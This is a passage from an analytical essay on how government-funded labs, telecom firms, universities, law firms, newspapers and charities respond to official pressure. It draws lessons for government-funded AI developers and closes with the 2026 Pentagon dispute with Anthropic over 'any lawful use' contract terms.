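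Woodruff's own record was mixed. Most of the claims he disputed resembled Livermore's official statements, some of which were his own. He had objected when Teller wrote that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, but three weeks later he described two of the three as in "excellent quantitative agreement". Livermore scientists disagreed about who was right, and GAO did not try to settle the question. Representative Pete Stark asked GAO to retract its report, which a congressman had called misleading and biased, but GAO stood by it (The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989)).

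Woodruff's own director had discouraged the letters, but no official in Washington had told Woodruff to keep quiet. A funded organization can therefore lose some of its technical independence without any instruction from the funder. The two men the Energy Department then chose to investigate were well qualified but had close ties to the laboratories it funded. George Dacey was a former president of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, and John Foster had once directed Livermore. Dacey concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views.

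The dispute became public because somebody mailed a copy of Woodruff's personnel complaint to a group of scientists, most of whom opposed the missile-defence programme. The group did not know who had sent it, and Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate" (Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987)).

In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington said that he favoured free expression within the laboratory but not "scientists going public on opposite sides" if this would damage the laboratory. He added that he backed Teller, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. A government might similarly welcome AI developers' criticism of one another's models but punish any developer that took the criticism to Congress or the press.

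### When both laboratories wanted to keep testing

In 1978 the two laboratories opposed President Jimmy Carter, whose administration funded them, when he sought a treaty banning all nuclear tests. That June, Batzel and Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, met Carter and argued that the country could not be confident in its weapons without testing. Agnew later said he was sure that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated their influence, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected and the treaty talks continued until 1980.

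This is evidence against the idea that a federally funded laboratory must do what the president wants. But both laboratories' work depended on tests that a ban would have ended, so they opposed it together without being ordered to. Carter therefore did not get an independent second opinion, and the effective number of laboratories on this question was close to one.

Carter heard the opposite view from people with less at stake. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos until 1970, wrote to him that August with Carson Mark, the retired head of its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. They told him that experts could keep the weapons reliable without nuclear explosions.

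The laboratories' directors changed their position in 1995, when President Clinton sought a complete test ban, but they again agreed with one another. They assured him that they could maintain the weapons without testing if the government paid for a large programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments, which would cost several billion dollars a year. The money does not fully explain the change, because the Cold War had also ended and simulations had improved.

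Funded AI developers might also share interests unrelated to government pressure. If they all expected a programme to pay for ever larger training runs, for example, none would have much reason to tell the president that smaller runs would be enough.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, after a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The formal charges concerned his past association with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the next spring, Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more", as Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* recounts.

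On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the vote mattered mainly as a public judgment on him. The majority cited his character and associations and said it was not punishing him for his opinions, though many scientists did not believe this. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

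Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and some staff were still snubbing Teller decades later, but neither laboratory stopped work. The government had removed one prominent critic, and every other scientist with a clearance could see the risk of offending officials, because a clearance is very hard to win back in court.

It is hard to tell how much this discouraged dissent, because historians cannot count the scientists who decided to say nothing at a later meeting. Woodruff's case suggests that some weapons scientists were still willing to object thirty years later, and the two directors were not timid when they lobbied in 1978.

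### One decision and several speech laboratories

Being nearly irreplaceable protected the weapons laboratories, but AI researchers in the 1970s had no such protection. In 1971 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. It cost about $15 million. Five organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bolt Beranek and Newman, started work on complete systems, and the agency dropped some of them partway through.

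The agency wanted a system that could handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words while misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system handled 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of the test sentences. Some competing systems fell far short of the agency's goal.

Researchers hoped for a second programme, but the agency declined to fund one. It had reasons to be disappointed with Harpy, which was slow and accepted only sentences that followed a very restrictive grammar. The agency's director at the time, George Heilmeier, also wanted research with clearer military uses. There is no sign that anyone was punishing the researchers. Still, one decision ended this funding for the group that had met the target and for those that had missed it, even though the groups had taken very different technical approaches.

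Speech research survived partly because IBM and Bell Laboratories continued it with company money. IBM's statistical methods later became the standard approach, and DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s. Developers with separate sources of income may therefore preserve a line of work that a single funder abandons, even if they don't help the groups that lost their grants.

### Three telegraph companies

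Neither the laser dispute nor the end of the speech programme involved an unlawful request, but American communications companies have received secret requests of doubtful legality at least twice.

During the Second World War, military censors could read international telegrams. As the war ended in August 1945, Army officers asked the three main telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies. This operation became Project SHAMROCK. Federal law generally prohibited the companies from disclosing customers' messages without legal process.

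An ITT executive refused outright. The officers then went to Western Union, which agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the arrangement illegal. They returned to ITT and suggested to a different executive that the company would not want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT agreed on the same condition, and RCA also joined. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975, reconstructed these meetings from Army records.

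A company can find it harder to refuse a government that is also asking other companies, even when no other company could do its work. The Army needed ITT's telegrams, which only ITT could supply, but Western Union's agreement gave the officers an argument to use on ITT. An official approaching five AI developers could likewise use one developer's agreement to persuade the rest, and a developer that could not contact the others could not check whether they had really agreed.

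The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part, and the executives remained nervous. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured the heads of ITT and RCA that the administration would protect them from prosecution. His successor repeated the assurance in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked for it again. The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the operation after its creation in 1952, and by the 1970s its analysts were selecting about 150,000 telegrams a month.

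The NSA's deputy director told Senate investigators that the companies had received no payment and had acted out of patriotism. If so, officials did not secure their cooperation with money. They relied on wartime habit, promises of legal protection and each company's wish not to stand out. A government-funded AI developer with plenty of private income might be just as open to such persuasion.

None of the three companies exposed SHAMROCK in thirty years. Few of their employees knew about it, and the first company to expose it would have had to admit handing over its own customers' telegrams. The NSA ended the operation in May 1975 under pressure from the Senate inquiry. Newspapers reported parts of the story that summer, and in November Senator Frank Church made his committee's findings public over the Ford administration's objections.

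### Telephone companies after September 2001

In October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some international communications without court warrants. The agency also gathered records of which telephone numbers had called which. It needed help from the companies that owned the networks, and most of the large companies helped.

The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. AT&T's part is well documented because one of its technicians, Mark Klein, gave a civil-liberties group internal papers describing a secret room in a San Francisco office where the company copied internet traffic. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied call records and that Qwest, a Denver telephone company, had declined. Verizon and BellSouth disputed parts of the report, and the newspaper later said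 it could not confirm that either had a contract with the NSA to supply the records. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked a draft report by the NSA's inspector general. It describes, without naming them, companies that took part and others that did not, some because they worried about legal liability.

Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, confirmed the refusal through his lawyer. By his account, the government asked for customers' call records in the autumn of 2001, he asked whether it had a warrant, and he refused when he learned that it did not. The requests continued until he left the company in June 2002.

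Qwest mainly served fourteen western states, so its refusal left a gap in the records but did not stop the programme. The refusal protected some of its customers for more than four years, but Qwest did not reveal the request during that time, and Nacchio spoke about it only after the newspaper had reported it.

Officials inside the government did more to change the programme. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that it was lawful. Bush renewed it without his certification, but altered it after several senior officials prepared to resign. These officials had more leverage than any single telephone company, because the president could not easily replace so many of them at once, or explain in an election year why they had all left.

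### Which requests become public

The New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the government's request. Its sources included government officials. Klein was a technician who acted alone, and the Senate discovered SHAMROCK. In these cases, no company's management decided to expose what the government had asked it to do.

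SHAMROCK proves that three competing companies can keep a doubtful programme secret for thirty years, and the X-ray laser case proves that a funded laboratory can challenge a rival's favourite project. A few such cases cannot show how often either happens, because some kinds of case are more likely than others to become public.

Suppose officials make twenty improper requests over several decades. In twelve cases every company complies, and in eight at least one refuses. If two of the twelve and four of the eight eventually become public, historians might conclude that at least one company refuses two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

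The historical record can also undercount refusals. If a company's lawyer objects and the official drops the idea, a journalist or a Senate committee has no reason to investigate. Such quiet refusals may be common. The record also depends on which documents survive. Investigators learned about ITT's first refusal only from an Army memorandum that somebody happened to keep.

The evidence from the weapons laboratories has a different problem, which is survivorship bias. These laboratories are famous partly because the government kept funding them. A laboratory that lost its funding after a dispute would have left fewer records and attracted fewer historians. The famous laboratories' long record of open technical argument may therefore be better than is typical of government-funded laboratories.

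### What refusing may have cost Qwest

Nacchio also claimed that the government had punished Qwest. In court papers that became public in October 2007, he said he had met NSA officials on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, hoping to win part of Groundbreaker, the agency's plan to pay private companies about $2 billion to run its office computers and telephones. He said the officials made a request he considered illegal, and that after he refused, Qwest lost work it had expected to receive.

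Some evidence supports his account. James Payne, a Qwest executive who attended the meeting, told federal investigators that Nacchio had treated the request as a legal problem and would not do something the company's general counsel had told him not to do. USA Today also reported that the NSA later hinted that Qwest might lose classified work if it refused to supply call records.

But Nacchio had a strong motive to make the claim. Prosecutors had charged him with selling Qwest shares in early 2001 while knowing the company was likely to miss its financial targets. He replied that he had expected large secret contracts to make up the difference. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, and in April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading. The appeals court eventually upheld the convictions. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated against Qwest.

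Censors removed the description of the February request from the published papers, so outsiders can't tell whether it had anything to do with the later surveillance. The NSA may also have preferred the winning bidders for ordinary reasons. If the government did exclude Qwest in 2001, the exclusion was not permanent. In March 2007 Qwest was one of three companies that won a place on a contract to supply telecommunications to federal agencies, worth up to a combined $48 billion over ten years. By then Nacchio had left and the surveillance was public.

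The companies that cooperated faced dozens of lawsuits from customers. In July 2008 Congress passed a law that let the attorney general have these cases dismissed by certifying that the companies had acted on written assurances that the president had authorised the programme and that officials had judged it lawful. A federal judge dismissed most of the cases the following year. A company asked to cooperate today would know that Congress has protected firms that complied. The only large company publicly known to have refused never established whether the government had punished it for refusing.

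## Studies of universities, law firms, charities and news media that depend on government

A handful of laboratories and telephone companies is too small a sample to show how organisations usually respond to official pressure. But in 2025 the Trump administration pressured dozens of universities and law firms within a few months, and most of them responded in public. Economists and sociologists have also studied newspapers, television channels and charities that take government money.

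### Universities with frozen grants

On 29 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on campus antisemitism. The government opened investigations at five universities and later expanded them to 60, according to WUFT (2026). Within weeks, agencies were withholding billions of dollars from several of the universities. Officials also demanded changes that had little to do with antisemitism, including new rules on admissions and hiring.

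The Trump administration froze funding at one or two universities at a time. Columbia lost $400 million in early March. Penn followed on 19 March, Princeton on 1 April, Brown on 3 April, Cornell and Northwestern on 8 April and Harvard on 14 April, according to Steptoe's *Universities Face Full Funding Freezes Amid Trump Administration Demands*. Northwestern first heard of its freeze from journalists, according to the university's *Agreement with Federal Government to Restore Northwestern Research Funding*. The administration froze funding at Duke and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that summer.

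| University | Federal money frozen | Share of endowment | Position at the end of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn | $175 million | 0.8% | Settled in the summer without a fine |
| Columbia | $400 million | 2.7% | Settled in July for $221 million |
| Brown | $510 million | 7.1% | Settled in July; $50 million to local workforce groups |
| Cornell | Over $1 billion | 9.3% | Settled in November for $60 million |
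| Northwestern | $790 million | 5.5% | Settled in November for $75 million |
| Harvard | Over $2.2 billion | 4.1% | Sued and won in the district court |
| Princeton | $210 million | 0.6% | No settlement |
| Duke | $108 million | 0.9% | No settlement |
| UCLA | $584 million | Not comparable | Researchers and faculty groups sued and won orders |

Northwestern was the sixth university to reach a deal, according to Bloomberg's *Northwestern Joins Columbia in Reaching Deal With Trump Team* (2025). The University of Virginia also reached one, though it was under investigation and had no comparable funding freeze. The terms varied widely. Columbia agreed to pay a $200 million fine and a further $21 million, while Penn paid nothing and made commitments mainly about women's sports, according to the National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Education Department Case Resolution Tracker*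 (2025). Axios' *Trump administration sharpens framework for university funding settlements* (2025) reported that Brown will pay workforce organisations in Rhode Island over ten years and pay nothing to the federal government.

Federal research money supplied about a fifth of Columbia's operating revenue and about 11% of Harvard's, which fits the idea that the more dependent universities settle. But revenue shares are hard to compare because some universities count hospital income as revenue, so the table compares the frozen money with each private university's endowment in June 2024. This is only a rough measure of how long a university could hold out, since donors restrict the use of much of its endowment.

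Among the eight private universities, the median freeze was 5.5% of the endowment for those that settled and 0.9% for those that had not. If the size of the freeze had nothing to do with settling, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight. The pattern also has large exceptions. Harvard had more at stake relative to its endowment than Columbia or Penn, but fought instead of settling. Penn settled over less than 1% of its endowment, perhaps because the government asked for so little.

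Settling cost much less than the money at stake. Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million over three years, less than a tenth of the about $790 million in frozen funds it would recover. Cornell may have got a better deal by waiting. In September 2025, The Cornell Daily Sun's *The State of the Ivies* described a possible $100 million deal, and two months later the university settled for $60 million, half of it for agricultural research.

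In Besley and Prat's model, a politician has to pay every media outlet for its silence, so each additional outlet makes capture more expensive. But Columbia, Cornell and Northwestern agreed to pay the government, about $305 million between them. A government that uses threats instead of bribes may therefore gain from having more targets, although it still has to investigate each one, negotiate with it and perhaps defend a lawsuit.

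Bloomberg's *Badly Bruised Universities Are Rushing to Cut Deals With Trump* reported that as more universities settled, the strain of lost and frozen federal money pushed the remaining ones to make a deal. Officials could also use earlier deals as a starting point for the next one. WHYY's *A look at colleges with federal money targeted by the Trump administration* reported that in talks with Harvard, the administration wanted far more than Columbia had paid.

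### What Harvard's lawsuit achieved

Harvard rejected the government's demands on 14 April 2025, and officials froze its grants the same day. In September, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation for the refusal. According to *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026), she found little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews.

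The government's appeal is mainly about which court should have heard the case. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, its lawyer said there was "no First Amendment right to money" and that Harvard's claim belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, The Harvard Crimson reported. The three judges seemed doubtful, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*. If the government wins on this point, other universities could have no quick way to recover their money, even if their constitutional arguments are good.

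The administration kept putting pressure on Harvard after the university won its funding case in the district court. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Files a Brief in Federal Funding Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026, while the appeal continued, officials opened an investigation into financial aid for Chinese students. The administration had also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students in May 2025, but a judge blocked the attempt. An organisation that defeats one form of government pressure may still face several others.

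Stoll (2026) noted in *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court* that Harvard made some limited changes in the direction the government wanted while denouncing the campaign as illegal. It is hard to tell how many of those changes Harvard would have made anyway. An AI developer might likewise fight an order in public while quietly giving officials part of what they wanted.

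Staff sometimes tried to resist when their managers would not. Columbia's faculty unions sued over the cuts without the university, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2025, according to The Harvard Independent. University of California researchers had more success. A federal judge in San Francisco ordered agencies to restore most of UCLA's suspended grants. In November 2025, in a case brought by faculty groups and unions, she also barred the administration from using funding threats to coerce the university. So a funded organisation's staff may be able to defend its independence after its leaders have decided to negotiate, but this depends heavily on the judge.

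### An offer to nine universities

On 1 October 2025 the administration tried a different method, sending nine universities a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education" that offered better access to federal money to those that signed. Signatories would promise, among other things, to freeze tuition for five years, limit foreign students to 15% of undergraduates, and change or abolish departments that belittled conservative ideas.

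MIT refused on 10 October, and its president said scientific merit alone should decide who receives research funding. Over the next ten days or so, Brown, Penn, the University of Southern California, Virginia, Dartmouth and Arizona also declined. Vanderbilt offered comments without signing, and the University of Texas at Austin gave no clear public answer. None of the universities in the original group had signed by the date officials had set for responses.

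Three of the universities that refused the compact also reached settlements. Brown and Penn had settled that summer, and Virginia settled five days after refusing. Each university's character and general dependence on Washington were nearly the same both times, so they do not easily explain why it settled in one case and refused in the other.

The government had already taken money from most of the universities that settled, whereas the compact mainly promised an advantage that a university could do without. The compact's demands were also broader and had no clear end. All nine universities received the same public text on the same day, so each knew what the others faced, and MIT's refusal gave the rest an example to follow. A single episode can't show which of these differences mattered most.

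One directive could reach every AI developer with almost no extra effort, but it would also show all of them that they have the same problem. Officials who approached the developers separately would do more work and might meet less resistance.

### Law firms threatened with exclusion

The pressure on law firms depended very little on federal payments. In March and April 2025 Trump signed orders against Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, mostly because of their past cases or the lawyers they had employed. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and required agencies to make government contractors disclose any business with the firms.

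The last provision threatened the firms' private income. Perkins Coie told a court that its 15 largest clients, which supplied about a quarter of its revenue, all had government contracts or competed for them. A client could protect its own contracts by hiring another firm. Anthropic warned investors of a similar risk to its customer relationships.

| Response | Firms |
|---|---|
| Sued and won in the district court | Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey |
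| Settled after receiving an order | Paul Weiss |
| Settled before receiving an order | Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman, Cadwalader |

The nine firms that settled promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work for causes that both they and the administration supported. Eight of them settled before Trump had signed anything against them, while four of the five firms that received full orders sued. The threat of an order was therefore more effective than an order at getting firms to settle, partly because a firm with no order against it had nothing to ask a judge to block.

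The firms may also have differed from the start. Those that sued were known mainly for litigation, and clients might admire them for fighting. Several that settled earned much of their income from mergers and other deals that need government approval, so their clients would have had more reason to leave if the firms had sued.

Rivalry between law firms made resistance harder. Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, told his staff that he had hoped other firms would support it, but some had instead tried to recruit its lawyers and clients. Competition gives an AI developer a reason to expose a rival's misconduct, as Hadshar and Davidson argue, but it can also help the government if rivals are ready to take the business of any developer that refuses its demands.

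More than 500 firms signed a court brief supporting Perkins Coie, though hardly any of the richest did. Four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, struck down the four orders in May and June 2025. The rulings protected only the firms that had sued, so those that had settled remained bound by their promises, at least on paper.

The government appealed all four rulings. In March 2026 it told the appeals court that it was dropping the cases, then reversed that decision a day later. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, has also sued to stop the administration from threatening other firms. Susman Godfrey represents the association. In the summer of 2026 the Justice Department again asked the judge to remove the firm because its lawyers might have to be witnesses, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*.

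### Government advertising in Argentina

Newspapers that carry government advertising depend on the state for part of their income, and their front pages are a daily record of what they are willing to print. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011), Di Tella and Franceschelli studied Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption in the national government of the day. The economists then compared each newspaper's monthly total with its income from government advertising, using 466 monthly observations.

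They found that newspapers gave less space to corruption in months when they received more advertising. A rise of one standard deviation in advertising, about 260,000 pesos at 2000 values, was associated with a fall in coverage of 0.23 of a front page a month, or 18% of a standard deviation.

Part of the link could reflect shared politics. A left-wing president may buy more advertising in a left-wing newspaper, which would have treated him gently anyway. To allow for this, Di Tella and Franceschelli compared each newspaper only with itself under the same president. The estimated link fell by more than half but did not disappear. The figure of 0.23 comes from this stricter comparison. When they also allowed for a separate trend over each presidency, the estimate fell further and was only weakly significant.

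Coverage of scandals involving the police, the church and trade unions had no clear relationship with government advertising. This suggests that newspapers did not lose interest in scandals in general in the months when the government spent more.

In the stricter comparison, the economists found no clear sign that newspapers with more advertising broke fewer stories or took longer to follow up others' stories. These newspapers seem to have reported the scandals but given them less space. They may have kept reporting them to avoid losing readers. For the two largest newspapers, each extra front page on corruption was associated with sales of about 1.8 million more copies a month, so hiding a major scandal completely could be expensive. A funded AI developer might similarly disclose a problem in a rival's model on page 80 of a technical report instead of announcing it.

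The newspapers that depended most on government advertising did not clearly show the strongest effect. In April 2004 the government supplied 29% of the advertising in Página 12, but less than 5% in Clarín. The estimated link was larger for Página 12 but much less precise, so it was statistically clear only for Clarín.

Officials could also affect private advertising. After the magazine Noticias sued the government for refusing to advertise in it, its private advertising fell by half, even though its circulation was growing. Many large advertisers were utilities and banks that depended on official decisions. The provincial newspaper Río Negro lost nearly all its provincial government advertising in December 2002 after reporting a bribery scandal. It went to court, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour almost five years later.

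The study can't prove that advertising money caused the reduction in coverage. Officials might dislike placing advertisements beside corruption stories. Most of the evidence comes from the presidency of Néstor Kirchner, and the advertising figures before 2000 are estimates based on measuring two days' newspapers each month.

The method's biggest limitation for detecting common-mode capture is that it compares newspapers with one another. Di Tella and Franceschelli point out that their tests would have found nothing if all four newspapers had cut their coverage equally. Someone who monitored AI developers by looking for an unusually quiet one would have the same problem.

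### The price of silence in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept unusually detailed records of his bribes, including receipts, contracts and films of many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid politicians, judges and the news media between 1998 and 2000.

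| Whom Montesinos bribed | Typical payment | Approximate monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 a month | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 a month | $250,000 |
| Television channels | Up to $1.5 million a month | Over $3 million |

Montesinos needed to bribe only some of the politicians. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed 12 opposition members to change parties and five more to act as informants. The other 52 could not stop him even if they remained honest, and because he could choose which members to bribe, none could demand very much. He likewise needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges.

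Television was different. One widely watched channel could expose him even if he had bought all the others, so each owner could charge a high price. One channel received five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. AI developers that knew of misconduct would resemble the channel owners, while developers asked to do a piece of work would be more like the politicians.

Factors other than bargaining power may also explain the prices. Channel owners were much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have interested them. But several channels were deep in debt, which probably made them cheaper. The figure for judges is partly a guess because many records are missing. The cash totals also leave out favours such as help with lawsuits and taxes.

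Montesinos could also use force. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, let it report on torture and on Montesinos's income. The government took away his Peruvian citizenship, which he needed to own a channel, and a judge gave control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The takeover provoked protests in Lima and condemnation abroad, so the government could not have done the same to every channel without serious political damage.

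One small cable channel, Channel N, took no bribes. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and Montesinos may have thought it harmless. It also belonged to the owners of El Comercio, a financially healthy newspaper that valued its reputation. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a video of Montesinos bribing another politician, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. Montesinos warned the other owners that if he fell, they would too, but they soon broadcast it as well. Fujimori's government collapsed within weeks.

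Peru is good evidence that one small, financially independent organisation can be enough to bring down a government. But El Comercio and other independent publications had criticised the government for years without bringing it down. Channel N had visual proof that was almost impossible to deny, and larger channels spread it. A small AI developer that discovered misconduct might also need documents or a working demonstration before anyone paid attention.

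### Charities that take public money and lobby

Studies of charities give the most encouraging results. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) begins with reasons to expect that government funding would suppress it. Charities may fear losing their grants, and many misunderstand the law. In a 2000 survey, 68% of the leaders of larger American non-profits wrongly believed that they could not lobby if they received government money.

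The sociologists' first data set was a 1998 survey of 1,236 religious congregations across the United States, which covered eight activities, such as lobbying, registering voters and organising demonstrations. Among congregations that received government money for social services, 59% had done at least one, compared with 41% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, religious tradition, community involvement and other factors, congregations with government funding were still more likely to have done each of the eight activities, though only four of the differences were statistically significant. The odds that a congregation had organised a demonstration or march were more than three times as high if it received public money.

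The second set followed 229 non-profit organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul from 1980 to 1994. Of those with public money in 1980, 35% lobbied over the next four years, compared with 13% of those without it. With similar adjustments, the researchers ran twelve tests of whether earlier funding predicted later lobbying. Three showed a significant increase, and the other nine showed no significant effect in either direction.

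Later research has found broadly the same, at least in the United States. *Fear the Government?* (2016) combined 38 studies and found a slight positive association between government funding and policy advocacy. In European Union lobbying records, by contrast, campaigning organisations that received a larger share of their budget from governments spent less on lobbying.

However, political activity is a weak measure of independence. Chaves and his co-workers did not know what the organisations lobbied for, so a charity that asked for a larger grant would count as politically active. The nuclear weapons laboratories lobbied hard in 1978 against a test ban that would have ended much of their work. Dependence on the government may make an organisation more active without making it more willing to oppose the government.

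Few of the organisations depended heavily on public money, either. About 3% of congregations received any, and seven in the sample got more than a tenth of their income from it. In Minneapolis and St Paul, 15% to 20% of organisations received more than two-thirds of their income from government. The sociologists found no consistent evidence that the effect turned negative at high levels of dependence, but warned that they might have had too few cases to detect this.

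The charities' money came from cities, counties and states as well as Washington, and no official was threatening all the charities at once. The study therefore describes the ordinary effect of receiving public money. The university freezes show what can happen when a government decides to use that money to coerce recipients. Developers in an AI programme might go for years without any sign of which situation they were in.

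### Why some gave way and others resisted

How much an organisation depends on government money seems to affect whether it resists government pressure less than one might expect. Harvard fought even though it had more money at stake than any other university lost, while wealthy law firms with almost no federal income settled. The losses they faced while waiting for a court ruling probably mattered more. A university can keep teaching during a lawsuit, but a law firm's clients and partners can leave within weeks, and the firm may not recover even if it wins. AI developers may be more like the law firms, since their most valuable researchers can also leave quickly.

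Harvard and the four law firms all won their first rulings, but most of the other universities and firms chose to settle, so access to a court did not help them. Their leaders may have doubted that a victory would last, or expected the government to find another way to punish them. Peru's television owners had even less reason to sue, because Montesinos controlled many of the judges.

Separate threats also make it harder for organisations to help one another. Suppose that settling costs each of five developers $100 million, and fighting alone costs $150 million. If all five fight together, fighting costs each only $60 million, because they share legal costs and the government can't easily replace any of them. But if the government approaches them one at a time, the first developer may settle because it doesn't know what the others will do. Each settlement leaves the remaining developers with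 fewer allies and more reason to settle.

A programme could make it easier for developers to resist together by requiring officials to send any new condition to all of them on the same day and to publish it. Judging by the compact, this might help, and publication would at least let a developer check an official's claim that its competitors had already agreed. The rule would do little against private hints, which may have persuaded several of the law firms before any order existed.

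The universities and law firms that settled did so in public. Anyone can read Columbia's agreement, and WBHM's *Trump has sued universities for billions. Here’s what the strategy tells us* reported that the president of the American Association of University Professors called the university deals "extortion". Voters, journalists and judges could see what the government had demanded and what it got, even though the universities had given in.

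The bribed television channels in Peru gave the public no such warning, because their contracts were secret and their news programmes continued as usual. An AI developer that accepted a classified, improper demand would resemble those channels much more than Columbia. Its competitors might not learn of the demand, and would then have no reason to prepare for one of their own.

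## The Pentagon's 2026 demand for unrestricted use of AI models

The Pentagon made its biggest demand on AI developers publicly, whereas Montesinos made his demands in secret. In January 2026 it told every company selling it AI services to accept the same contract term. Anthropic refused part of it, while the other three companies that had won the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards reached agreements. This case comes closest to a direct test of whether several AI suppliers will refuse a demand from the same buyer.

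### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

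In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Agencies can, for example, buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them into individual profiles. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

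On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Each developer therefore knew that its competitors faced the same demand.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. Army officers made much the same argument to ITT in 1945, after Western Union agreed to hand over telegrams.

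Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

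Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, Anthropic's cloud suppliers.

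The talks were not quite over when Anthropic received its formal designation letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei revised contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here," but the two sides did not reach a deal.

### How quickly the agencies obeyed

Trump's ban had no apparent basis in any statute, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). Agencies obeyed it anyway. The General Services Administration and the government's personnel office cut off Claude the same day. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "[p]er POTUS". Within about a week, the Treasury, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce departments had begun removing the company's products or blocking access to them.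 The agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complied too, although Congress had designed both to be less dependent on the president. A contractor working for ten agencies would have had little more protection than one with a single contract. This is good evidence for treating the executive branch as one funder, at least when the president gives the instruction himself.

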